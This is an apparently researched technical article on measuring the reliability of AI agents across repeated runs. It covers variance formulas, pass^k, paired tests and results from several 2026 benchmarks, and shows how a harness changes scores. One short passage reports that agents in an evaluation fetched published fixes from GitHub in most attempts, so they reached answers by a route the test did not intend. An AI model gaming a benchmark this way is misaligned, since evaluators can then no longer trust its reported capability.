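Wang calculated how far apart two models' scores must be on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming tasks, for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. At an accuracy of about 50%, comparing overall scores requires a gap of 11 points. Comparing the models task by task reduces this to about 8 points, and also averaging over many runs reduces it to between 2 and 4.

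Extra runs help more when comparing two systems on the same tasks than when measuring one system's accuracy, because pairing removes much of the between-task variance but not the run-to-run noise. Suppose two systems each have the variances from the budget example, and the true gap between them has a variance of 0.02 across tasks. For an 80% chance of detecting a five-point gap at the 5% significance level, the number of tasks must be about 7.85 times the expression in brackets above, divided by 0.05².

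| Runs per task | Tasks needed when comparing overall scores | Tasks needed when comparing task by task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,260 | 820 |
| 5 | 650 | 210 |
| 10 | 580 | 140 |

Miller uses the same formula to argue that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000 questions, based on an example that requires 969. The example's assumptions halve the variance, but the calculation mistakenly reduces it by only a third. The corrected figure is about 730 questions.

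The standard error published for a gap between two scores may apply only to the tasks in the benchmark. Milletarì and Kundu compared a model before and after extra training. Its accuracy on 104 booking tasks rose from 53.4% to 62.7%, with standard errors of 3.3 and 3.5 points. If the two scores were treated as independent, the 9.3-point gap would have a standard error of 4.8 points and fall just short of significance. They report a standard error of 1.1 points, which is what run-to-run noise alone would produce with 20 runs per task, so it appears to leave out how the gap varies from task to task. Training raised the success rate on 62 tasks and lowered it on 24, so the standard error for booking tasks in general should be larger.

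For results that are simply yes or no, McNemar's test counts the tasks on which the systems differ. If only system A succeeds on a tasks and only system B succeeds on b tasks, the test calculates

(|a − b| − 1)²/(a + b)

and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) applies it to whether an agent solves a task on every run, which makes it a test of reliability. Suppose B solves 12 more tasks on every run than A does. If the split is 16 to 4, the value is 6.05 and the difference is significant. If it is 26 to 14, the value is 3.03 and it isn't. The overall scores could be identical in both cases.

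### Ten runs of SWE-bench Verified

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how much a benchmark score varies across repeated runs of the same system. They combined three models with two harnesses and two temperature settings, then ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 60,000 attempts.

The gap between a combination's best and worst scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points. Qwen3-32B averaged 23.9% with one harness, but its individual scores ranged from 21.4% to 26.4%. The standard deviation of the scores was between 0.7 and 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. Setting the temperature to zero did not reduce it.

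In one pair of runs at temperature zero, Qwen3-32B produced the same first 93 tokens, then described its search slightly differently in each run. In one, it searched a single file, put its fix in the wrong place and failed. In the other, it searched a whole directory and succeeded.

With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the difference between two single scores of an unchanged system has a standard deviation of 2.1 points. A second run would therefore score at least two points higher than the first about 17% of the time. A developer who makes a change that has no effect and tests it once has the same chance of reporting an improvement of at least two points. Chance is much less likely to produce larger differences. Another model, DeepSWE-preview, averaged 31.4% at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at temperature zero with the same harness, an 11-point difference that is far more than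 chance could explain.

Bjarnason and colleagues calculated how many runs of the full benchmark each system needs for an 80% chance of detecting an improvement at the 5% level:

| True improvement | Standard deviation 0.7 points | 1.5 points | 1.8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 runs | 36 runs | 51 runs |
| 2 points | 2 runs | 9 runs | 13 runs |
| 5 points | 1 run | 2 runs | 3 runs |

These numbers apply to the 500 tasks in the benchmark. If the true gap between two systems has a variance of 0.02 across tasks, as in the earlier example, 500 tasks leave a standard error of 0.6 points however often the evaluator runs them. A one-point gain would fall within the 95% margin of 1.2 points, so even unlimited runs could not show that the gain holds for software problems in general.

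The models in the study scored between 16% and 64%. At 95% accuracy, the standard deviation of a score on 500 tasks is at most about one percentage point. But the gaps between leading systems also tend to shrink near the top of a benchmark, so this noise can still matter.

### From a pilot to a final report

An evaluator rarely knows the two variances in advance, so the first step is a pilot on a random sample of tasks, for instance 50 tasks with four runs each. Earlier results on the same benchmark can replace the pilot if they include repeated runs of a similar system. The evaluator can then estimate both variances with the corrected formulas given earlier. This calculation should use the results for each task rather than the spread of a few overall scores. In Wang's example of 100 tasks and five runs, using the task results made the variance of the noise estimate about 500 times smaller.

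Small pilot studies can give misleading estimates, particularly when tasks come in groups. With problems derived from six original questions, Qiu's predictions of how much grouping would widen the error were off by −38% to +20%. With 15 questions, the range was −11% to +16%. Qiu recommends at least 15 groups, with several tasks from each.

The evaluator chooses the smallest number of runs per task needed to answer the reliability question, which is at least five for pass^5. The variance formula then gives the number of tasks. If the pilot gives the variances from the budget example and the target is a standard error of 0.02, five runs per task require (0.08 + 0.12/5)/0.02², or 260 tasks. Because the pilot estimates are uncertain, 300 would be safer. The evaluator should fix both numbers before the main test, since someone who keeps adding runs until a difference looks significant will find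 too many false differences. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library that handles paired comparisons and accounts for repeated runs of the same task.

The report should then give:

- the number of tasks, the number of runs per task, and the number of groups if tasks are related
- accuracy with its standard error, and whether that error refers to these tasks or to tasks in general
- the within-task and between-task variances, with the correction for a small number of runs
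- pass^k with its interval and the reason for choosing k
- how many tasks the system solved on every run, on some runs and on none
- for a comparison, the average gap, its paired standard error, and the number of tasks on which each system did better
- the results for each task and run, so that other people can compare their own systems task by task

For the plan with 100 tasks and ten runs, a summary might read: "Accuracy was 72%, with a standard error of 3.0 points for similar tasks and 1.1 points for these tasks. The within-task variance was 0.12 and the between-task variance was 0.08. The model solved 34 tasks on every run (95% interval 25% to 44%), 63 on some runs but not all, and 3 on none."

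## What repeated testing has found in current models

Several large studies in 2026 ran the same tasks repeatedly on leading models. All of them found that models sometimes fail tasks they can do, but the studies disagree about whether this problem shrinks as models become more capable. They disagree partly because they combine the results of repeated runs into a score in different ways.

### Two years of models on two benchmarks

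Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku were among the oldest, and GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash among the newest. Each model attempted 165 GAIA tasks and the 26 τ-bench airline tasks with sound answer keys. Each model ran every task five times, for a total of 955 runs, not counting the paraphrase and fault tests.

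Accuracy climbed over the period, but the researchers' overall reliability score rose only slightly. The gains were moderate on τ-bench and very small on GAIA, perhaps because GAIA's open-ended tasks can go wrong in more ways. Princeton University's *Key Findings*, a page of the project's online tracker, still listed the same conclusions in late November 2026. It covers the same 24 months of model development, so its findings may not apply to newer models such as GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2.

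The overall score averages several kinds of test. Only one of them measures whether repeated runs have the same result.

| What the test measures | Share of overall score | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| Same result on repeated runs | 1/9 | Modest at best, with no reliable improvement across both benchmarks |
| Similar actions | 1/9 | Similar kinds of action, but in a varying order |
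| Similar cost and time | 1/9 | Large variation, especially on GAIA |
| Coping with tool faults | 1/9 | Most models near the maximum |
| Coping with changed data formats | 1/9 | Most models near the maximum |
| Coping with paraphrases | 1/9 | Large differences between models |
| Predicting its own success | 1/3 | Better calibrated, but not always better at spotting failures |

If a model's outcome consistency rose from 0.3 to 0.7 and nothing else changed, its overall score would rise by only 0.04. Another two-ninths of the score comes from the two tests on which most models were already near the maximum. Averaging therefore accounts for some of the gap between accuracy and overall reliability.

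The outcome consistency result is stronger evidence that models still produce different outcomes when they repeat a task, because measuring consistency with five runs per task gives scores that are too high on average. The true values are probably lower than the published ones.

Smaller models often matched or beat larger ones on consistency, but this doesn't make them the safer choice. Suppose a small model solves each task 5% of the time and a large one 70% of the time. The small model has the higher outcome consistency, 0.81 compared with 0.16, because it almost always fails. The large model has a 17% chance of solving a task five times in a row, while the small one has practically none.

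The same property of the score may explain why, for most models, consistency rose or fell steadily as tasks got harder across GAIA's three levels of difficulty. The researchers had expected it to be lowest at the middle level. A strong model should become less consistent as its success rate falls from 90% to 50%, and a weak one should become more consistent as its rate falls from 50% to 10%.

### Whether agents know when they will fail

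An unreliable agent is easier to use if its confidence ratings show which of its answers are doubtful. Rabanser and colleagues had each agent rate its confidence after finishing a task, then checked the ratings for calibration and discrimination. An agent is well calibrated if, for example, it succeeds on 80% of the tasks where it reports 80% confidence. It discriminates well if it reports higher confidence on the tasks where it succeeds than on those where it fails.

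An agent can be well calibrated without discriminating between its correct and incorrect answers. If it succeeds on 70% of tasks and reports 70% confidence every time, it is perfectly calibrated, but its reports don't help anyone decide which answers to check. In the Princeton study, calibration improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones.

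For the overall score, the researchers combine both qualities in the Brier score, which they compute as 1 minus the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the result (1 for success, 0 for failure). This score depends on accuracy, although the researchers describe their measures as independent of it. An agent that always reports its true average success rate scores 0.75 if that rate is 50% and 0.91 if it is 90%, even though it can't tell which tasks it will fail in either case.

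Wrong answer keys also affected the calibration results. An agent that confidently does the right thing looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. Calibration on τ-bench improved after the researchers removed the faulty tasks.

### How precise the Princeton results are

The 26 τ-bench tasks are few for comparing models. If the variance were 0.08 between tasks and 0.12 within tasks, running each task five times would give a standard error of about 6.3 percentage points for accuracy on similar tasks, compared with about 2.5 points for the 165 GAIA tasks. The study's error bars show one standard error on each side, so they cover the true value only about two-thirds of the time. Small differences between two models on τ-bench are therefore weak evidence of a real difference, although a trend across 15 models is stronger evidence.

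The researchers also used only one harness for each benchmark. On τ-bench, the model received a list of tools and called them directly. On GAIA, it alternated between reasoning and acting, and could use a web browser, files and a code interpreter. The researchers acknowledge that another harness could produce a very different reliability profile. For instance, a harness that made the agent check a booking before changing it might remove some errors from every model, or help some models much more than others.

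### Paraphrases and faults

In the Princeton study, the models differed much more clearly in how they handled paraphrased instructions than in how they handled technical faults. Most agents handled timeouts and malformed responses well, but some did noticeably worse when a customer worded the same request differently. Rabanser and colleagues call this counterintuitive.

The score for each test is the accuracy under the changed conditions divided by the ordinary accuracy, with a maximum of 1. Because of this cap, a chance drop in accuracy lowers the score, but a chance gain can't raise it above 1. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 72% under both conditions, and it attempts the 26 airline tasks five times under each. With a within-task variance of 0.12, noise alone would lower its average score to about 0.98. A score of 0.97 is therefore no evidence of sensitivity to wording, but noise of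 this size can't explain large differences between models.

The comparison between paraphrases and faults also depends on how many faults an agent encounters. Going by the published pseudocode, automatic retries hid most of the injected faults, and agents saw a fault in only about 2% of tool calls. At that rate, a run with ten calls would include a visible fault about 18% of the time. The finding that paraphrases do more damage applies to this low rate of faults.

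Ye and colleagues used much higher fault rates in Claw-Eval. They tested three models on the benchmark's 161 general workflow tasks, such as scheduling and retrieving data from several services. Each call to a simulated service had a 0%, 20%, 40% or 60% chance of a fault. Rate limits and server errors each made up 35% of the faults, and delays of two to four seconds made up the other 30%. If every error reaches the agent, a run with ten calls has a 78% chance of at least one rate limit or server error even at the 20% setting.

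The share of tasks that a model passed on all three runs fell by up to 24 percentage points, while the share it passed at least once barely changed. Claude Opus 4.6 held up best:

| Claude Opus 4.6 | No faults | 60% of calls affected |
|---|---|---|
| Passed at least once in three runs (pass@3) | 80.8% | 77.0% |
| Passed on all three runs (pass^3) | 70.8% | 56.5% |

Ye and colleagues conclude that faults damage consistency (pass^3) far more than peak capability (pass@3). The numbers support the simpler explanation that faults lowered the success rate on tasks the models could usually do. If the success rate on a task falls from 90% to 80%, pass@3 falls from 99.9% to 99.2% and pass^3 falls from 73% to 51%. The pattern reverses for a hard task. If the success rate falls from 20% to 10%, pass@3 falls from 49% to 27%, while pass^3 falls only from 0.8% to 0.1%.

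The accuracy of Claude Opus 4.6 fell too. Without faults, it passed 70.8% of the tasks on all three runs and another 10% on one or two. Counting each task in that 10% as between one-third and two-thirds of a pass gives an accuracy between 74% and 77%. The same calculation gives between 63% and 70% at the highest fault rate, so accuracy dropped by roughly four points or more.

The scoring rule may account for part of the drop. A run passes if its score is above 0.75, and part of the score depends on how many kinds of tool the agent got working again after an error. Runs without faults get full marks for this part. If this part counts for a fifth of the score, an agent that does 80% of the work scores 0.84 without faults and passes. If it does the same work but recovers only half the tools that failed, it scores 0.74 and fails.

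Resilience to faults varied between models in a way their ordinary scores didn't predict. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM 5 Turbo had almost the same pass^3 without faults, at 55.9% and 57.1%, but faults lowered Gemini's score nearly twice as much. A company whose internal services often time out would need to test fault resilience separately.

### Easy questions that have to be right every time

Google DeepMind released *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) on 24 November 2026. It tests newer models on much easier material, with 544 questions on tasks such as counting objects, following simple instructions and reading signs. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many in the foreground have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

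The questions come in 136 families, each with an original question and three variants. The variants use different names, layouts or details, and these changes may alter the answer but should not alter the difficulty. The researchers ran each of 18 models six times on every question, with no tools and no conversation, so the results describe the models without an agent harness.

The top five models answered 96% to 98% of single runs correctly. Their average fell to 85.8% when they had to answer every question in a family correctly on all four runs. In *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, Faisal (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra came first, with 97.8% on single runs and 92.4% on families. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 80.5% on families, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7%, and the weakest model scored 18.6%.

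The family score estimates the chance that 16 runs, four on each of the four questions, are all correct. Because the researchers have six runs of each question, they use the unbiased formula for pass^4. If a model answers a question correctly on c of its six runs, the estimate for that question is

pass^4 = C(c, 4)/C(6, 4) = C(c, 4)/15

They multiply the four estimates in a family to get its score, then average over the 136 families. This is equivalent to checking every way of choosing four runs from each question, which gives 15⁴ or 50,625 combinations per family, and counting the share with no mistakes. A model can therefore receive partial credit for a family:

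| Correct runs out of six on the four questions | Family score |
|---|---|
| 6, 6, 6, 6 | 100% |
| 5, 6, 6, 6 | 33% |
| 5, 5, 6, 6 | 11% |
| 4, 6, 6, 6 | 7% |
| 3, 6, 6, 6 | 0% |

One mistake in 24 runs removes two-thirds of the credit for a question family, which lowers the benchmark score by half a percentage point. Journalists sometimes confuse question families with individual questions. Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, concludes that the best model gets roughly one in 13 easy questions wrong. That figure refers to families, and the best model got about one question in 45 wrong on any single attempt.

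GPT-6.2 Astra's mistakes fell mostly on a small number of families, and it was almost perfectly dependable on the rest. If it had a 97.8% chance of success on every question, it would get 16 runs in a row right only 70% of the time, but its actual score was 92.4%.

The ranking is also somewhat uncertain. With 136 families, a score of 92.4% has a standard error of at most 2.3 points, so a small gap between first and second place could be due to chance. DeepMind has published only 28 of the families, to keep the others out of training data. On those 28, the same score would have a standard error of up to five points.

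### Repetition and variation in one score

The family score doesn't distinguish a model that gives different answers to the same question from one that always fails a particular variant. For example, two imaginary models could both have an accuracy of 75%. The first always solves three of the four questions in each family and never solves the fourth. The second has a 75% chance of solving any question on any run.

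| | Always fails one variant | Erratic on every question |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 75% | 75% |
| Four correct runs of the same question | 75% | 32% |
| All 16 runs of a family correct | 0% | 1% |
| At least one of the 16 correct | 100% | 100% |

The first model's repeated runs always agree, yet its family score is even lower than the second model's. Kelly and colleagues also calculate pass^4 for each question separately, which does distinguish the two models and is the better measure of run-to-run variation.

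They also report a "family reliability gap", the difference between the last two rows, which ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points across the 18 models. They interpret it as how often a model that can solve a family fails to do so dependably. But the row with the higher scores requires only one correct answer to any of the four questions in 16 runs. A model with a 25% chance of answering each question correctly would reach 99%, so even a score of 100% is weak evidence that a model can solve all four questions.

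Kelly and colleagues count 5,552 wrong answers from 1,492 failed model-question pairs. That is an average of 3.7 wrong runs out of six per pair, which suggests that models often failed the same question repeatedly rather than once. Retries would help less with such questions than with occasional errors.

### How the exam chose its questions

Humanity's First Exam includes only questions that some model failed, so it does not measure how often models fail on easy questions in general. The researchers ran each original question four times on five models and kept it if at least one run failed. They kept a variant if at least one of seven models failed it.

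Some questions will have qualified because of a rare failure. Even if all five models succeeded on an original question 99% of the time, there would be an 18% chance of at least one failure in 20 runs. Other questions may have qualified because of the weaknesses of one small model, since a failure by Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite alone was enough.

The choice of panel could also affect the ranking. Three of the seven models came from Google, three from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, so the exam may over-represent questions that are difficult for Google's and Anthropic's models. If newer models share weaknesses with older ones from the same company, this would favour OpenAI, whose models took the first two places. None of the seven panel models was among the 18 in the final results, which avoids the most direct form of this bias. Measuring the remaining bias would require questions chosen without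 looking at any model's answers.

Building a test from a model's mistakes also tends to select faulty questions, because a wrong answer key makes every good model fail. The researchers began with 315 complete families and discarded 64 because fewer than three of four people solved the original question. They then examined the remaining 251 and removed 115 of them, nearly half, for problems such as ambiguous wording, wrong answers and variants that changed the task.

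Gemini 3.1 Pro graded the answers. To check the grading, the researchers had Claude Fable 5.2 review the answers marked wrong, and it judged about 3% of them possibly correct. For GPT-6.2 Astra, that would be about two of roughly 72 mistakes, which would change its family score by at most about one point. The check would have missed any wrong answers that Gemini marked correct.

People were right 90.8% of the time on the original questions in the final exam, while the top five models scored 96% to 98% on single runs. This doesn't prove that the models are better at these questions, because people answered only the original questions and worked without calculators or copy-and-paste. The 90.8% may also be slightly too high, because the researchers had dropped the questions that two or more of the four people got wrong. Nobody measured how often a person would answer all 16 correctly, so there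 is no human figure to compare with the 92.4%.

### Why runs of the same task diverge

Lee attributes mixed results to agents drifting away from the route that successful runs usually take. This fits the Princeton finding that agents choose similar kinds of action on each run but vary the order. It also fits Yagubyan's finding, from 1,140 runs, that agents were right more often on tasks where their tool sequences were stable.

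Yagubyan compared different tasks, so difficulty may explain part of that link. Comparing a successful and a failed run by the same model on the same task rules out this explanation. Even then, the unusual route might be a result of the failure. For example, an agent that has received the wrong customer record may start searching in odd places because of that error. To show that drift causes failures, an experimenter would have to return randomly chosen runs to the usual route and check whether they succeed more often than the rest.

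Agents can also fail a task while calling the right tools. Ye and colleagues classified 648 cases in which a model failed a general workflow task on all three runs. Choosing the wrong tool accounted for only 2.5% of them, while each of the five most common problems accounted for more than 14%. These cases don't contradict Lee because they are consistent failures rather than mixed results. But they suggest that a monitor that checks only which tools an agent calls would miss most of the tasks it never completes.

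Current models are weak at visual perception in both Humanity's First Exam and Claw-Eval. Kelly and colleagues attribute 73% of wrong answers to errors in visual perception, though only 58% of the questions include an image. Faisal reports that misjudged positions, directions and paths made up 31% of all wrong answers, and miscounted objects another 23%.

In Claw-Eval, nine models that can process images attempted 101 tasks involving videos, documents and visual programming. The ratio of pass^3 to pass@3 was 0.37 for videos and 0.53 for documents and images. Ye and colleagues suggest that uncertain perception makes runs vary more. Low success rates would also reduce the ratio, which is 0.52 for a task with an 80% success rate and 0.14 for one with a 50% rate. Models passed few video tasks on every run, so the lower ratio may simply mean that the videos were harder.

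More reasoning before answering can help some models and tasks more than others. Raising the reasoning budget from low to high increased Gemini 3.1 Pro's pass^3 on general workflow tasks by 23.6 percentage points, while GPT-5.4 gained at most 3.7 points. On Humanity's First Exam, extra reasoning helped much more with text and symbols than with images. A reliability figure measured at one reasoning setting may therefore poorly predict the same model's reliability at a lower one.

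Training can also raise reliability without adding much capability. In Milletarì and Kundu's comparison, accuracy rose but pass@20, the chance of at least one success in 20 runs, hardly changed. If training raises the success rate on a task from 60% to 80%, pass@20 stays at almost exactly 100%, while the chance of five successes in a row rises from 8% to 33%.

### Does greater capability bring reliability?

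Rabanser and colleagues conclude that capability gains have produced only small improvements in reliability. Wiedmann and colleagues, by contrast, found that configurations of a coding agent with higher average scores varied less between runs. Both patterns can appear during the same steady improvement. Suppose successive versions of a model raise the success rate on every task from 20% to 95%:

| Success rate on every task | Pass@5 | Pass^5 | Outcome consistency |
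|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 67% | 0.03% | 0.36 |
| 50% | 97% | 3% | 0 |
| 80% | 99.97% | 33% | 0.36 |
| 95% | nearly 100% | 77% | 0.81 |

Between the first two rows, capability improves greatly, while pass^5 hardly changes and consistency falls. In the lower rows, capability is close to its maximum and both reliability measures rise quickly. A researcher who studied only the first stage would report that reliability lags behind capability, even though better models are more reliable in the last stage. The lag alone is therefore not evidence that developers need a separate method for improving reliability.

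Models with similar capability but different reliability provide better evidence. In Claw-Eval, Ye and colleagues ran 14 models three times on 199 tasks, made up of the general workflow tasks and 38 professional consultations. These are the results for six of them:

| Model | Passed at least once | Passed on all three runs | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82.4% | 70.4% | 12.0 |
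| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.9% | 67.8% | 15.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 78.4% | 60.3% | 18.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.9% | 57.8% | 25.1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 68.8% | 37.2% | 31.6 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 30.7% | 5.5% | 25.2 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro passed the same share of tasks at least once in three runs (pass@3), but the share Claude passed on all three was ten percentage points higher. That gap is about twice its standard error when the two sets of results are treated as independent. Comparing the models task by task would probably strengthen the evidence.

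This pair is something of an exception, though. Across all 14 models, the correlation between models' ranks on pass@3 and pass^3 is about 0.9, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Some of that agreement is automatic, since both figures come from the same three runs and a model can't pass a task every time without passing it at least once. Even so, a buyer who knew only a model's pass@3 could make a fair guess at whether it was among the most or least reliable. The buyer couldn't tell how many tasks it would pass every time.

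Accuracy predicts reliability better than pass@3 does, because it reflects how often the model succeeds. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also had a higher average task score than Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 81.4% against 77.3%. The clearest example of a difference in reliability that accuracy doesn't explain remains Zhou and colleagues' test of two models on programming problems, in which the slightly less accurate model solved more problems on all five runs.

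The evidence on model size is mixed. The Princeton researchers often found smaller models more consistent. In Claw-Eval, Claude Opus 4.6 had a smaller difference between pass@3 and pass^3 than the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4.6, but Google's cheaper Gemini 3 Flash had a smaller difference than Gemini 3.1 Pro (21.2 points against 25.1). Each pair differs by three or four points, or six to eight of the 199 tasks, which is too few to establish whether smaller models are more consistent.

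Rabanser and colleagues answer the objection that a sufficiently capable model would make separate reliability measures redundant by noting that agents are still well short of 100% accuracy. Humanity's First Exam shows that small differences in accuracy can matter a lot near 100%. If a model has the same chance of success on every question, raising its accuracy from 96% to 98% raises the chance of 16 correct runs in a row from 52% to 72%. The top five models all fell within that range of accuracy, yet their family scores ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%. These differences could arise without reliability being a separate ability, but a user who needs every run to succeed would notice them far more than the two-point difference in accuracy.

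## Comparing designs while holding the model fixed

People use a language model through an interaction design, which is everything between their need and the model's output except the model itself: the wording, order and pacing of information, the tools, the retries and the checks. The harness implements much of this design. Two products usually differ in both model and design, so comparing their test results doesn't show how much of the difference comes from each.

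Results on ARC-AGI-3 show how misleading this can be. The benchmark consists of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules and goals an agent has to work out by playing. ARC Prize's *Results* page lists OpenAI's GPT-5.6 at 7.78% and its successor GPT-6 at 99.95%, in the same column. But GPT-5.6 was tested in the standard harness, which treats every company's models alike, and GPT-6 in a harness adapted to OpenAI's models. In the standard harness GPT-6 scored 62.7%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. So about 55 of the 92 points separate the two models in the same harness, and the other 37 appeared when the harness changed. The headline of The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* slightly overstates the harness's effect, since the model accounts for most of the rise.

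A fixed-model comparison removes this confusion by keeping the model and tasks the same and changing only the interaction design. Any difference in the results must come from the design or from chance. Milletarì and Kundu's training experiment instead changed the model and kept the design the same.

Score differences between designs can be larger than the gains developers announce for new models. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro, a set of software tasks, in a standardised harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness. Papers often present gains of two to four points as meaningful advances in a model.

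### Setting up the comparison

The evaluator first fixes everything the two designs should share: the dated model version, its temperature and reasoning setting, the tasks, the grader and the computing budget. The evaluator also fixes the version of each harness, because popular harnesses have more than two releases a day (Liu and Han, 2026, *What Does a Harness Buy?*).

Both designs should also have the same access to the answers, ideally none. In Liu and Han's early runs, the agents could use the web, and those running DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the published fix from GitHub in 71% of attempts. The researchers discarded those runs and blocked the network. Worked examples can also leak answers. According to *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), other researchers found that one of τ-bench's own agent designs shows the model examples that overlap with the benchmark's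 test tasks.

Next, the evaluator changes one element. *MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026) describes a harness as three procedures: one builds what the model sees at each step, one carries out its actions, and one decides when to stop. Swapping whole harnesses changes all three at once. That comparison is enough for a buyer choosing between finished products, but a developer can't learn from it which part made the difference. Wang and colleagues therefore also built a simple harness in which they could switch off one mechanism at a time, such as the summaries of old history or the running plan.

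Even a single change to a design changes other things too. For example, adding an instruction to check the booking before paying a refund also makes the prompt longer and changes its wording, either of which could affect the result. A control prompt of similar length and tone, but without the check, helps separate these effects. If the original design scores 72%, the control 76% and the new design 79%, the check accounts for only three of the seven points gained.

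Some incidental changes are hard to foresee. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) compares three harnesses, two of which gave the agent a different copy of the program Node from the one the grader used. The mismatch spoiled 13 attempts in which the agent rebuilt part of the software and the grader then crashed. The best way to catch such problems is to read a sample of failed runs from each design.

Runs of the two designs should be mixed in random order over the same period, and each run should start fresh. If all of design A's runs take place on Monday and all of B's on Tuesday, an unannounced model update on Monday night will look like an effect of the design.

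The computing budget is the hardest thing to hold equal, because some designs work by using more computation. An evaluator can give both designs the same limit on tokens or money, or let each use what it normally would and report the amount used next to the score. Wang and colleagues gave every run the same one-hour limit and counted any extra model calls, such as those for writing summaries, towards the budget.

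The analysis then compares the designs task by task, using the paired standard errors described earlier. It should also include a second set of runs of the unchanged design, to show how much results vary without any change to the design.

### A worked example with 50 tasks

An evaluator tests one model on 50 tasks. Under design A, the model always succeeds on 30 tasks, succeeds 60% of the time on ten, and never succeeds on the other ten. Design B adds a step in which the agent checks its work. This raises the 60% success rate to 95% and leaves the rates on the other 40 tasks unchanged.

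| | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (30 + 10 × 0.6)/50 = 72% | (30 + 10 × 0.95)/50 = 79% |
| Pass^5 | (30 + 10 × 0.6⁵)/50 = 62% | (30 + 10 × 0.95⁵)/50 = 75% |
| Pass@5 | (30 + 10 × (1 − 0.4⁵))/50 = 80% | (30 + 10 × (1 − 0.05⁵))/50 = 80% |

Pass@5 was already close to its limit under design A, because five tries at any of the middle ten tasks almost always include a success. Design B made the model dependable on tasks it could already do, so by the definitions used here, reliability rose and capability stayed the same. Readers who saw only the accuracy might think the system had learned to do something new.

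The evaluator can only estimate these figures. With five runs per task under each design, the seven-point gain has a standard error of about 2.5 points when generalized to similar tasks, so it is clearly distinguishable from zero. With one run per task, the standard error would be 3.9 points, and the same gain could plausibly be due to chance.

The gain also has to be worth its cost. If software tests can confirm a correct result, design A can try again after a failure. With up to three attempts per task, it also reaches 79% accuracy, using an average of 1.5 runs per task. If one run of design B costs more than 1.5 runs of design A, retrying with design A is the cheaper way to get the same accuracy.

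### Other patterns and what to do about them

Other changes to design A would produce different combinations of the three measures.

| Change from design A | Accuracy | Pass^5 | Pass@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 72% | 62% | 80% |
| The ten erratic tasks rise from 60% to 95% | 79% | 75% | 80% |
| The ten impossible tasks rise from 0% to 35% | 79% | 62% | 97% |
| Six of the erratic tasks always succeed and four never do | 72% | 72% | 72% |
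| The 30 dependable tasks fall from 100% to 90% | 66% | 37% | 80% |

**Impossible tasks become possible.** Accuracy rises to 79%, as it did with design B, but pass@5 rises instead of pass^5. This could happen if the new design gives the agent a document or tool it had lacked. In that case, the earlier failures came from the design, and replacing the model might have been an expensive mistake. The system still fails these tasks about two times in three, so the next improvement to try is a check or clearer instructions.

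**Accuracy stays the same while the other two measures become equal.** A design that makes the agent follow a fixed script can have this effect, because the script works for some tasks and rules out the approach that others need. The system then behaves like system A from the opening section, which is better suited to an airline than to a programmer who can test and retry.

**If dependable tasks become erratic**, the design has probably added a new source of failure, such as a tool that times out in one run out of ten. This fault cuts pass^5 from 62% to 37% but hardly changes pass@5, so anyone who looks only at best-case results will miss it. The model can clearly do the tasks, so the remedy is to fix the tool.

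If none of the measures changes, the design element that was varied may not matter, or the model may be limiting the results. Running a second model under the same design helps distinguish these explanations. If the second model solves the ten impossible tasks, changing the model is the obvious choice. If it also fails, the tasks may need information that the design doesn't supply, or the answer key may be wrong.

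Evaluators should also be cautious about saying that a system never solves a task, because a few runs aren't enough to tell an impossible task from one the system rarely solves. Gains on some tasks can cancel out losses on others, so evaluators should count both before concluding that changing the design had no effect.

### ARC-AGI-3 in two harnesses

GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, is a real example of the same model tested in two harnesses. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that it scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 in a harness adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% in the standard one.

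The two harnesses differ mainly in what information they keep between moves. The standard harness keeps any notes the model writes. The adapted harness, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, also keeps the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and uses compaction, which summarises a conversation when it grows too long.

OpenAI had drawn attention to these two features in July, when Bigio and Sanders's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described how the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol ran in the official harness. After every move, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning, so the model had to work out the game again from a list of its past moves and some brief notes. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. Keeping the reasoning and summarizing older messages instead of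 dropping them raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, while using about a sixth as many output tokens.

ARC Prize has published the fullest set of results for GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra. It tested the model in both harnesses at six reasoning settings:

| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
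| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
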